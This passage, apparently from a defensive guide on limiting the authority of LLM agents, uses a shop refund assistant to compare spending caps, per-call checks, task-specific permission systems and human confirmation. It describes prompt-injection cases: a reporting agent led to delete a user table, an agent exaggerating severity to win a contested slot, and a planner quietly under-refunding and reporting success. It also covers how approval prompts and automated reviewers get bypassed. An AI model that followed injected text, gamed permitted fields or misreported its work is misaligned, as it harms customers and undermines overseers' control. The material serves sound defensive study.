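This holds whether the planner guesses, gets stuck in a loop or follows a stranger's instruction. The usual loss would be far smaller. If the shop makes ten refunds a day, averaging 39 euros each, and 1% go to the wrong person, it loses about 3.90 euros a day on average.

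Whether the daily loss stays within 500 euros depends on how the developer counts refunds. If the counter resets at midnight, the planner can issue ten refunds just before and ten just after, for 1,000 euros in a few minutes. A rolling 24-hour window, as in the code above, prevents this. But in that code, two calls that arrive together could both read a count of nine and both go through, so the function has to reserve a place in the count before it pays. Any other software that issues refunds with the same key must use the same counter, or the shop's total loss can exceed 500 euros a day. If nobody checks the refunds for a week, the loss can reach 3,500 euros.

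A limit must also be high enough for ordinary business. On a day with 100 genuine refund requests, a limit of ten would leave 90 customers waiting. Raising the limit to 100 would increase the worst possible loss to 5,000 euros. The rule of one refund per order, for no more than its price, then matters more than the limit, because only people who bought something can get money back, so an attacker would have to buy a lamp first and could get back only its price.

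The calculation doesn't cover `send_email`. The shop can limit the number of emails, but there is no obvious way to put a monetary value on the harm from one that reveals a customer's order to someone else.

### Whose identity a call uses

A database grants permissions based on the account that has signed in, so functions that share an account each get all of its permissions. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this problem using a reporting function that was only supposed to read data but signed in as an administrator. Adversarial text led the agent to send a command to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. The database ran the command and logged it as an ordinary administrative command from an authorised account.

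A separate account for each function would have prevented this. For actions on behalf of a person, the shop should also use that person's identity, which has to come from their login and not from anything the planner writes. In AWS's gateway, the user's name comes from the token issued at login, so a planner can't act as John by putting his name in an argument. The two AWS pages differ here, though, because the second version of the refund policy permits the user "refund-agent". If all staff used the assistant through such an account, the gateway would still cap the amount but couldn't tell the manager from the temporary worker.

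Acting under the user's identity can also give the assistant too much access, since the manager may be able to open the wage records. The assistant should be able to do only what both the user's permissions and its own job allow. OAuth, the usual standard for giving software limited access to a person's account, can enforce part of this limit. However, Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary OAuth permission such as `email.send` doesn't restrict the recipient, so the shop still needs to do that in its own code.

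### Separate test and production credentials

At PocketOS, the agent was working in a test environment with a token that also worked in production. The two environments are separate only if production systems refuse every test credential and no production credential is stored where a test agent can read it. The developer can check the first condition by trying the test key on the real payment service. Checking the second takes more searching, because passwords can be stored in unexpected places. Ma and colleagues found working credentials written directly into the code of 46 out of 254 public database servers, including 252 passwords and 83 complete connection strings. A coding agent that can read such code can sign in with those credentials.

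### Where software checks a call

The rule that a refund needs a lookup first depends on what happened earlier in the session, so the framework is a convenient place to enforce it. Microsoft's *What are Filters?* describes Semantic Kernel's function invocation filter, which receives the function and its arguments before the call runs. The function runs only if the filter calls `next`.

```python
@kernel.filter("function_invocation")
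async def refund_needs_lookup(context, next):
    if context.function.name == "issue_refund":
        if context.arguments["order_id"] not in orders_found:
            return   # the refund does not run
    await next(context)
```

The shop's code fills the `orders_found` list from the results of `find_order`. A complete version would also return a refusal message, since a filter can replace a function's result.

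Agent Framework's equivalent, function middleware, works in nearly the same way. According to Microsoft's *Agent Middleware*, it receives arguments that have already passed validation. It can also end the whole loop, but this may leave a call without a result and make the conversation unusable, so returning a refusal is usually better. In newer versions, middleware can stop a run by raising a `MiddlewareTermination` exception, as shown in Microsoft's *Penghentian & Pagar Pembatas*, an Indonesian edition of its documentation.

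Developers can easily misconfigure these hooks. If a Semantic Kernel application calls the chat service directly without passing it the kernel object, the filters never run. When a developer registers several filters through dependency injection, a common way of assembling .NET programs, the order they run in isn't guaranteed. A filter that changes an argument could then run after the one that checks it.

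Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off between possible places for a check. Close to the model, software knows more about the task but is easier to bypass. Close to the resource, it is harder to bypass but often knows only which credential signed in. For the shop:

| Place | What it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Framework filter | Whether the planner looked the order up first | Calls that don't pass through the framework |
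| Code of `issue_refund` | Price, earlier refunds, daily count | Other software with the same payment key |
| Payment service | Whether the payment exists and how much of it remains to refund | Which employee asked, and why |

The shop needs all three, but if it could have only one, the one in the payment service would be best, because every payment goes through that service. OWASP's seventh measure, complete mediation, gives the same advice, as does Google's guide for Android developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*.

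When the receiving system can't tell its callers apart, a developer can check requests before they reach it. Ma and colleagues' system assigns each function server a maximum permission level (read, write or administer) and inspects database queries as they leave the server's process. In their demonstration, it blocked a deletion that the credential allowed. The check added 28 microseconds to an average query and reduced median throughput by 13.6%. It doesn't distinguish between tables, so a server with read permission can still read everything its credential covers.

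No standard yet ensures that every call in every framework passes an independent check. In September 2026 OWASP took over the Agent Control Standard, a project meant to help with enforcement while agents run.

### An instruction in the prompt

The shop could instead add a sentence to the prompt: "Never refund more than 50 euros." This takes no programming, and current models usually obey clear rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested banking assistants on rules about the order of steps, such as checking a customer's identity before disclosing anything. Three of the four set-ups never broke these rules in 144 episodes, and the fourth broke them five times. In Kanchi's test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined to interfere with the other agent in all 100 runs, although only a written assignment prohibited interference.

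Across all its conduct rules, though, the banking study found violations in roughly one episode in ten. When an assistant had to search for the relevant rule and the search missed it, the rate was 17.1%, compared with 10.3% when the search succeeded. (With 111 misses, that difference is only borderline significant.)

Agents given a written policy still sometimes attempt actions it forbids. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) put a checking layer around such agents in a version of tau-bench. The layer refused at least one call in 68 of 600 airline conversations and 131 of 1,368 retail ones. In 24 of the refused retail calls, the agent had chosen an invalid refund destination. The agent still completed its task in about four-fifths of the conversations with a refusal.

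Some rules can't work as instructions because the planner lacks the facts it needs to apply them. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies cases where nothing the agent reads mentions the restriction, such as when only the personnel department may see a file. If `find_order` doesn't return the purchase date, the planner can't apply a 30-day limit, however clearly the prompt states it.

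Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a model that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still leaves 1% for attackers to exploit. An attacker can keep rewording a comment until one version works, but rewording it doesn't change the result of a check in code such as `order.price > 50`.

Code enforces only the rules written into it. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into automatic checks on function calls. Of the 40 violations that got past the checks in retail tasks, 21 involved two rules that the checks didn't include, one of them about where refunds may go. The prompt should therefore still contain the whole policy, including the rules that haven't been coded.

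### How many servers ask for too much

Ma and colleagues compared the setup instructions of the 254 database servers with the queries in their code. In 207 of them (81.5%), the instructions specified a higher class of access than the code used. Forty-seven specified root, superuser or all privileges, and in 31 of those the code only read and inserted rows. One server's instructions recommended a superuser account to read three tables.

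The true share in use could be lower, because careful developers may ignore the instructions. Some servers also run whatever query the model writes, and the comparison doesn't cover these queries because they exist only at runtime. The share could also be higher, because the comparison uses only three classes of access and so counts a server that needs one table but can read them all as having the right amount. The study is good evidence that the default advice gives too much access, and people in a hurry tend to follow it.

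Other surveys measure what servers can access, whether or not they need it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, found that 1,438 of 2,562 MCP applications used network functions and 1,237 used system resources. These counts include plenty of legitimate access, such as a weather function's use of the network. But less popular plugins, which presumably fewer people have reviewed, often contained a disproportionate number of high-risk operations. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a tool that checks a server's code for file access, network requests and command execution, then monitors the server as it runs in a container.

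Deployed servers may also fail to control who calls them. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites a scan of 7,973 MCP servers reachable over the internet, most of which lacked OAuth credentials. Permissions also tend to grow. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, describes servers that request more access for each new feature and keep that access when the feature is dropped. The shop should repeat its review whenever a server changes.

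### Errors the limits allow

A 39-euro refund to the wrong Ana still passes every check in the shop's policy.

Kanchi found a similar gap in a second test, where two agents each had a security incident to resolve and competed for one slot. Software that blocked actions on the other agent's incident reduced avoidable missed deadlines from 15 in 40 runs to at most one. But an agent could still take the slot by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, which the software didn't block because the agent was permitted to set that field.

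Calls that are acceptable separately can also break a policy together. Pandey and Jain (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested nine models on pairs of runs that jointly broke a policy. The models approved nearly all the runs when they saw each one alone, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs in a pair. In the shop, the assistant might refund Ana's lamp on Monday, and a colleague's assistant might send her a free replacement on Tuesday. To catch this, the function that sends replacements has to check the order's refund status, so its developer must have thought of the combination.

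### A function that runs any code

Suppose the developer adds `run_python` so that the assistant can add up last month's refunds, and runs the code in the same process as everything else. The planner's code can now read the payment key and contact the payment service directly, without going through the filter or `issue_refund`, so the cap and the daily count no longer apply. If the key can refund any payment from the past month and the shop took 60,000 euros in that time, the worst loss rises from 500 euros to 60,000.

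When code runs in the same process as the developer's limits, only limits enforced outside that process still hold, such as a spending cap at the payment service. The developer can restore the others by running the code in a sandbox that has no credentials or network access and can move money only by calling `issue_refund`.

### A job that no short list fits

Christodorescu and colleagues compare general agents with phone apps, whose developers can request a fixed set of permissions because each app has a fixed purpose. A general agent's permissions have to be worked out from the user's latest sentence alone. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in a project tracker, which requires permission to write in one comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires only permission to read, so the agent should lose the permission to write.

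The developer of such an agent can still forbid actions that no request should need, such as deleting backups or changing the agent's own permissions. Splitting the job among several assistants also helps. The shop could have one for refunds, one for stock and one for marketing, each with a short list of functions, but when a request involves two assistants, staff would have to carry it from one to the other by hand. If that is too inconvenient, the permissions have to change with each request.

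## Permissions that change with the task

Suppose the shop replaces its separate assistants with one that handles refunds, stock and marketing, using 24 functions. Ana's refund needs only three of them. If the assistant's permissions are fixed, they will be either too broad for her refund or too narrow for the next job, reordering lamps. According to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, companies typically choose broad permissions, giving their agents credentials for every function the role might ever need.

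A task-specific policy is made for one request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a policy that would let an agent send email when a user says "email Alice an update", but not when the user only wants a summary of unread messages.

### A policy written from the request

In Progent, a model writes the policy and ordinary code enforces it. Before the planner starts, the model reads the staff member's request and the list of functions. For Ana's refund it might write the following, in simplified notation:

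```
allow find_order   when customer == "Ana"
allow issue_refund
allow send_email
```

As in AWS's gateway, the code blocks any call that no rule allows, and rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it. When the code blocks a call, the planner gets a message explaining why and can try something else.

Once `find_order` has returned the order, the policy can be more precise:

```
allow find_order   when customer == "Ana"
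allow issue_refund when order_id == 4417 and amount <= 39
allow send_email   when to == "ana@example.com"
```

A model also proposes this update. It first decides, without seeing the call's result, whether the call could affect the policy. It reads the result and writes a new policy only if the call could. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the two policies. The new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if it allows no calls that the old policy P didn't. In notation, the condition is A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that P allows. Any other update needs approval, even one that removes ten permissions and adds one. If the comment on Ana's order leads the model to add `update_address`, the solver detects the addition, and the old policy stays in place until somebody approves the change.

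Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while reading material that contains injected instructions. GPT-4o was both the planner and the policy writer.

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every widening approved | 1.0% |
| Updates, with every widening refused | Slightly under 1.0% |
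| A careful person reviews the first policy and every widening | 0% |

The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, again with every widening of permissions approved. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used functions whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the functions the task needed.

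The main results provide little evidence about the solver, because it can't stop anything when the software approves every widening of permissions. They do show that GPT-4o usually wrote good policies and that the first policy provided most of the protection. The 0% result depends on a reviewer who never approves a payment to an unknown recipient. Shi and colleagues also left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because a policy that lets an agent book hotels can't prevent them.

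Restricting function arguments seems to matter. An older defence has a model choose the functions a task needs at the start and hides the others, but it doesn't restrict arguments. It stopped fewer attacks than Progent and caused more ordinary tasks to fail.

### Permissions computed from the plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) computes the policy with a solver instead of letting a model write it. Services such as Gmail and Slack publish which OAuth permissions each of their operations accepts. MiniScope uses this documentation to build a hierarchy in which one permission is broader than another if it covers all the same operations and more. The planner submits its plan, and the solver finds a set of permissions that covers every call in it, minimizing the sum of the number of operations each permission allows.

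Suppose the shop's systems offer four permissions:

- reading orders, which covers 2 functions
- managing orders, which covers those 2 and 4 more
- sending email, which covers 1
- full access, which covers all 24

A plan to look up an order and email the customer could run with full access, which has a score of 24, or with permission to manage orders and send email, which has a score of 7. The solver chooses permission to read orders and send email, which has a score of 3. Choosing permissions is harder for real services because their permissions overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised in more than one way, so choosing the narrowest permission for each call separately doesn't always give the smallest total score.

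If the plan needs a permission that the agent lacks, the user can grant it once, for the session or permanently, or refuse it. MiniScope keeps the real credentials and attaches them only to calls that the granted permissions cover. In one example, a user asks an agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete the email afterwards. The planner adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope prompts the user to grant full access to Gmail, which the user would not expect a reply to need.

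Zhu and colleagues made up requests for ten real applications and compared the solver with models asked to choose the minimum permissions themselves. Proprietary models scored 70% to 83% for optimality and open models 20% to 34%. The solver also found six real connectors with more permissions than they needed. The evaluation measured minimality, delay and user effort, so it has no attack rate to compare with Progent's.

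The solver minimises permissions for the plan, which may need more than the request does. If the plan includes an unnecessary deletion, the solver includes permission to delete, and the user has to notice. MiniScope also doesn't restrict arguments, so a planner with permission to refund one customer named Ana can also refund the other.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that there may not be a single minimum either. Suppose the planner can get Ana's email address through a permission for orders, which covers five read-only functions, or one for the mailing list, which covers two functions, including one that emails every customer. Neither permission contains the other. MiniScope's cost rule would pick the mailing list permission because it covers fewer functions, although most shop owners would prefer the one for orders.

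### Hiding functions until a step needs them

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) narrows the planner's access at each step. Before deployment, it uses the agent's code to list its functions, runs them to confirm what they do, and rewrites their descriptions. A model labels each function low-risk or high-risk. By default, read-only functions are low-risk and functions that change something are high-risk.

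While the agent runs, the software checks the calls the planner proposes. If all of them are low-risk, every low-risk function is available. If all are high-risk, only the proposed functions are available. If the planner proposes a mix, such as `find_order` and `issue_refund`, the low-risk lookup runs and the high-risk refund waits for a later step. A second model then judges each high-risk call, based on a short summary of the task so far.

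The filter gives less protection than it seems to, because it allows whichever high-risk function the planner proposes. If the comment on Ana's order leads the planner to propose `update_address` alone, only the judge can block the call. The judge's input excludes the planner's reasoning but includes a summary that draws on the functions' results, so the comment could influence the judge too.

Betser and colleagues report that their defence had the lowest attack success rate of those they compared on AgentDojo, and that the protected agent completed more tasks than an unprotected one. They took the results for Progent and three other recent defences from those systems' own papers, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gap. Attacks succeeded more often when the judge was removed, so the filter isn't enough alone. The rewritten descriptions cut the success rate of a different attack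 to zero. In that attack, a function's description contains hidden instructions to call other functions.

Causal gating sets and enforces the policy without using a model. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026), developers write a contract for each function, stating what facts it needs, what facts it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. Software uses the contracts to search for a route from the current state to the goal, and shows the planner only the functions for the next step. A risky function stays hidden until its authorisation is on record.

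In the shop, `delete_customer` might require the fact `deletion_approved`, which only a manager's click can establish. A comment asking for a deletion wouldn't make the function available. If no trusted source can supply a missing authorisation, the software stops and asks for help.

Iyer and Babu built 80 tasks in which a dangerous function looks useful, then injected instructions to use it. In the table, the first agent is a simple program that obeys every injected instruction it can. The last column covers seven hosted models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. All seven had the same rates.

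| Functions shown | Attacks on the obedient program | Attacks on each hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | Not tested |
| Those useful for the next step | 25% | 25% |
| The same, with causal gating | 0% | 0% |

These figures are so uniform because Iyer and Babu built a dangerous shortcut into 20 of the 80 tasks, which is exactly 25%. The test confirms that a planner can't call a function the software withholds, but it doesn't measure how many attacks this would stop elsewhere. When the researchers let injected text forge the authorisation, the rate with gating went back up to 25%. The benchmark also has a loose standard for authorisation, since reading a file is enough to establish that its deletion is approved.

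Once a function is visible, causal gating doesn't check its arguments, so a planner with permission to email Ana can still email a stranger. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found the same gap in common agent frameworks, which let developers choose which functions are visible but don't authorise each call by default.

### Leasing authority by the minute

Checking every call doesn't ensure that an agent gives up permissions when it no longer needs them. *CreepScope* (2026) treats these as separate properties. For example, if staff choose "always allow" whenever MiniScope prompts them, the assistant will eventually have the wide list of permissions the shop wanted to avoid.

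In elastic least privilege, a proposal Parkinson and colleagues published in October 2026, an agent starts with a small baseline of authority and can request more within limits set by its owner. Each addition is a lease that expires, and the agent pays for it by the minute from a budget that refills over time. The planner sees the price of each option and can return authority early to save money. Software outside the model issues the credentials, collects the payments and withdraws the leases.

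The price depends on two things. The first is the power of the authority, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The second is how close the session is to a forbidden combination. The main one consists of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change or send something outside, much like the "lethal trifecta". Closeness is the fraction of these properties that the session has had so far, and the cost is:

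cost per minute = total weight × 1 / (1 − closeness)

The multiplier is 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two. With all three, it would be infinite, so the software rejects the request.

Suppose the shop has removed customers' comments from its order records, so that reading an order involves sensitive data but no untrusted input. If the assistant's baseline includes none of the authority below, the prices are:

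| Authority held | Properties | Total weight | Multiplier | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | 1 of 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Read orders, issue refunds | 2 of 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Read orders, issue refunds, change payment settings | 2 of 3 | 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 | 3 | 39 |
| Read orders, issue refunds, read comments | 3 of 3 | – | – | Refused |

Adding refunds also doubles the risk score for reading orders, from 1.5 to 3, because it brings the session closer to the forbidden combination. With the original `find_order`, which returns the comment along with the customer's details, the first lookup would give the session two of the three properties. The software would then refuse any refund, so Ana couldn't get her money until the developer changed the function.

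Repeated requests cost even more. Parkinson and colleagues describe a simulated attack in which an injected instruction makes a coding agent request access to one private repository after another. By the eighth request, the total cost has risen from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and a ninth would exceed the agent's budget. The owner then gets one question covering 22 repositories instead of 22 separate questions. In another simulation, an agent fixing a failed build starts with read access, requests write access only when it needs it, and gives up both permissions after the fix. This costs 93 units, compared with 240 for holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start.

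Nobody has tested elastic least privilege as a complete system. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers in both simulations to illustrate the idea, and the simulated planner responds to prices because they programmed it to.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, tests one part of the proposal. It added a label to each function in ToolPrivBench, such as "administer, cost 9/10", without enforcing anything. Eight models tried all 544 tasks. The labels made most models slower to use a higher-privilege function. The share of tasks in which Qwen3.5-397B used one before trying every alternative fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. But in most of those tasks it tried each alternative once, got a temporary error each time, and then used the higher-privilege function.

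The share of tasks that models completed without any higher-privilege function shows the effect better. The instruction in this table is Yang and colleagues' earlier prompt to prefer minimal privileges.

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
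| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The labels alone helped less than the instruction, and for the last two models, adding them to the instruction made the result worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores low because it usually tried each lower-privilege function once, then stopped and reported the failure, which is fairly reassuring. The experiment had no leases or budget, and its prices never changed, so it did not test whether planners would respond to a price that rises as they gain authority.

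### When a model writes the wrong policy

A model that writes a policy from a request can misunderstand the request. If a staff member types "sort out Ana's lamp", the model may allow a refund when they meant a replacement, or allow both in case either is needed. Surapani and colleagues warn that dividing work into tasks can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. Zhu and colleagues object that an instruction to follow least privilege is itself natural language, which a model may interpret differently each time. An attacker's text that misleads the planner may also reach the model that writes the policy.

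One defense is to write the policy before the agent reads anything from outside. Progent does this for its first policy. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) similarly sets an upper limit on a coding agent's authority for the whole task before any code or function results are available. Sub-agents get their authority from within that limit. As with a plan fixed in advance, a comment on Ana's order arrives too late to change the limit.

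This works only if the request contains no malicious instructions. A staff member may paste a customer's message into it, along with any such instructions in the message. The policy writer also reads the function descriptions, which may come from a third-party server.

Some requests also don't contain enough information for the model to write a narrow policy. If a staff member types "do what Ana asks in her email", the model has to read the email first. Shi and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user tells an agent to carry out the to-do list in a message from Alice. Their first policy allows only a search for that message, and the permissions for everything on the list need approval later.

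Progent's solver is a strong safeguard for these later additions. In March 2026, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* criticised Progent because an injected instruction could cause an update to relax the policy. In the May version, the solver stops updates from relaxing the policy unless they are approved. In the tests, even attacks written to mislead the update step succeeded only slightly more often, although the software approved every update that relaxed the policy.

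The solver doesn't protect against a first policy that is too broad. The first policy for Ana's refund allows `send_email` to any address until an update narrows it. If that update never comes, the agent can follow an injected instruction to email her details to a stranger, because the policy already allows it.

MiniScope and causal gating avoid policies written by a model. MiniScope instead relies on the plan being right and on the user approving the right permissions. Causal gating relies on the contracts being right, so a developer who labels `delete_customer` low-risk exposes it without any authorisation. Developers can at least review contracts before deployment, and an attacker can't change them by writing a comment.

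The best protection against a bad policy is probably a fixed limit that no task-specific policy can override. Noyan's design includes maximum permissions for each role and a list of forbidden combinations. The shop's existing refund limits would also hold even if a model wrote a bad policy. Progent lets developers set general rules that take priority, but when one of these rules allows a call, Progent doesn't check the task-specific policy. A general rule allowing `find_order` therefore lets the planner look up any customer during Ana's refund.

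### Wrongly blocked calls and delay

A policy that is too narrow blocks legitimate work. Suppose Ana also paid 5 euros for postage, but the policy limits her refund to the lamp's price of 39 euros. The software blocks a refund of 44 euros and prompts the planner to try other arguments. The planner may then refund 39 euros and report the task finished, leaving Ana 5 euros short without the staff knowing.

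Causal gating can also block legitimate work if its penalty for risk, λ, is too low. It chooses the route with the lowest score, which is the number of steps plus λ times the route's total risk. A high-risk function counts as 4, so a one-step route that uses one scores 1 + 4λ, while a safe three-step route scores 3. If λ is 0.25, the software chooses the risky route, which scores 2. It then hides the risky function because it isn't authorised, and if nothing can supply the authorisation, the task fails. If λ is 2, the risky route scores 9 and the software chooses the safe one. In Iyer and Babu's test, a λ of 0.5 blocked half the tasks that needed authorisation, while a λ of 2 blocked none. The lower setting did not lead to any successful attacks.

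The four designs also differ in what they cost when they work properly:

| Design | Ordinary tasks completed | Extra time or expense | Need for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | About the same | Extra requests to a model | 6% of policy updates |
| MiniScope | Unaffected if the plan stays within granted permissions | 1% to 7% more time | 18% to 60% in a simulation of three months of Gmail use |
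| AgenTRIM | More than without it | About 85% more time, twice the expense | None by default |
| Causal gating | All, at the recommended setting | About 17% more tokens | Only if no function can supply an authorisation |

Researchers haven't agreed on how to compare such systems. Surapani and colleagues argue that comparisons should measure wrongful denials, the burden on users and delay as well as the attacks prevented. These drawbacks matter more for some assistants than others. An assistant that only issues refunds needs the same three functions every time, so a fixed list with limits in code protects it about as well as changing permissions would, without the delay. For the assistant with 24 functions, waiting 37 seconds for a refund that used to take 20 is worthwhile if it keeps a comment on an order from reaching the mailing list.

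## Confirmation before a call runs

A confirmation is a pause in which a person or a second model must approve a call or plan before it runs. Progent asks a person before it widens a policy, and MiniScope asks before it uses a permission nobody has granted, so both systems depend on the answer they get. Most agents have some form of confirmation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is running.

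Unlike a confirmation, a notification tells staff about a call without holding it up. A clarifying question such as "Which Ana?" also differs from a confirmation, because it asks for information the planner lacks rather than approval. A confirmation doesn't change what the planner's credentials allow, so the payment key has the same permissions after a staff member approves a refund as it had before.

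### One call, a class of calls or a plan

The narrowest confirmation covers one call with its exact arguments. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, the user can overrule the automated reviewer when it blocks an action, but this allows only one retry of that exact action, according to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*.

A confirmation can also approve all later calls of the same kind. In the shop, a button labelled "always allow refunds" would save staff many clicks, but it would also approve a later refund to the wrong Ana. Such rules often allow more than they appear to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any command that starts with `python` or the name of a similar program. A Python program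 can do nearly anything its user can, so such a rule effectively allows every command. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found similarly broad rules inside OpenAI. One settings file even let Codex start another copy of itself with all approvals switched off.

Approving a whole plan takes one decision instead of several, and staff can see how the steps fit together. But if the plan is written before the planner looks up the order, it contains steps like "refund `order.price` to the customer in `order`", and staff can't see who gets the money or how much. The planner can also depart from the approved plan unless the framework compares each later call with it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user has to choose what happens after approving a plan. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user can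 have an automated check review the calls that follow or can approve each edit personally.

The best time to ask for confirmation of Ana's refund is after `find_order` returns and before any money moves. One prompt can then cover both the refund and the email, with the real name and amount filled in.

### What the prompt has to show

The simplest prompt the shop could use is "Allow issue_refund?" It looks the same whether the planner has the right Ana or the wrong one, and whether the refund is 39 euros or 3,900. This version gives staff something to check:

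> Refund **39 euros** to **Ana Ruiz** for the table lamp in order 4417, and email her about it? You asked to "refund Ana for the broken lamp and tell her". The money leaves the shop's account immediately, and getting it back would mean charging her card. Another customer, Ana Costa, also bought a lamp this month (order 4471).

Ordinary code should fetch the details for the confirmation prompt from the shop's records, including the customer's name, the refund amount and the existence of a second customer named Ana. If the planner wrote the prompt, a planner that had picked the wrong customer would describe the refund as going to the right one.

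*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) proposes four principles for confirmation prompts. The prompt should quote the user's original restriction, show the exact action as trusted software recorded it, state the combined effect of this action and the earlier ones, and link each claim to its evidence. If the arguments change after approval, the software should check again. Otherwise a staff member could approve a 39-euro refund and the shop could pay a different amount.

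Many real prompts show a command and leave the user to work out its effect. Zhong and colleagues found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of their 290 reports of misused files.

### Whether people read the request

The argument for confirmation has four premises:

1. The person reads the request.
2. They understand it.
3. They have the facts they need to tell a good call from a bad one.
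4. They would refuse a bad one.

The prompt stops a bad call if all four conditions hold. If each held only 80% of the time, independently of the others, the prompt would stop about 41% of bad calls.

The first premise fails completely when users turn prompts off. They had done so in 80 of the 290 reports, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the hundreds of prompts a session can otherwise produce. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Users who leave the prompts on may develop approval fatigue, a tendency to approve requests without checking them after seeing many.

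Anthropic's August 2026 study, the most detailed evidence on user confirmation, found that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't paying attention. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97 of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves 99.1%. The 39% also partly reflects the interface, because users have to reject a plan to change it. Still, someone who asks for changes has probably read the plan, so the contrast suggests that people pay more attention to plans.

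An experiment in the same study tested attention directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it didn't run anything dangerous. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of them (89%).

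The testers also added almost nothing to the check. They stopped six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the share of stopped commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers stopped the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked through them quickly from the start. Fatigue probably explains much of the drop, but this experiment can't show how much.

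Anthropic makes the product that did well in this comparison. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so a wrong approval did them no harm. Developers whose own databases were at stake would probably stop more than one dangerous command in seven, but they would have to stop more than six times as many as the testers did to match the automated check.

The study also examined harm in real use, drawing on sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. It included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automated review. The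 rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so the manual sessions may have included more dangerous work. The percentages also describe flagged sessions, so they don't show how often an ordinary session causes harm.

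### Whether people understand it and have the facts

A person can read an approval request carefully and still lack the information to judge it. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an external auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note cause the agent to fill a file named `report.csv` with individual invoice entries, and the agent then asks for approval to send it. The function and the recipient are both permitted and the file name is unremarkable, so the request doesn't reveal that the wrong data went into the file several steps earlier.

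The researchers asked 80 volunteers to review requests like this one. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made twelve decisions, six on harmless requests and six on requests that broke the user's restrictions. The first interface showed a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments. The third added the user's original instructions and a full chronological log. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and showed their combined consequence.

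| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and log by time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

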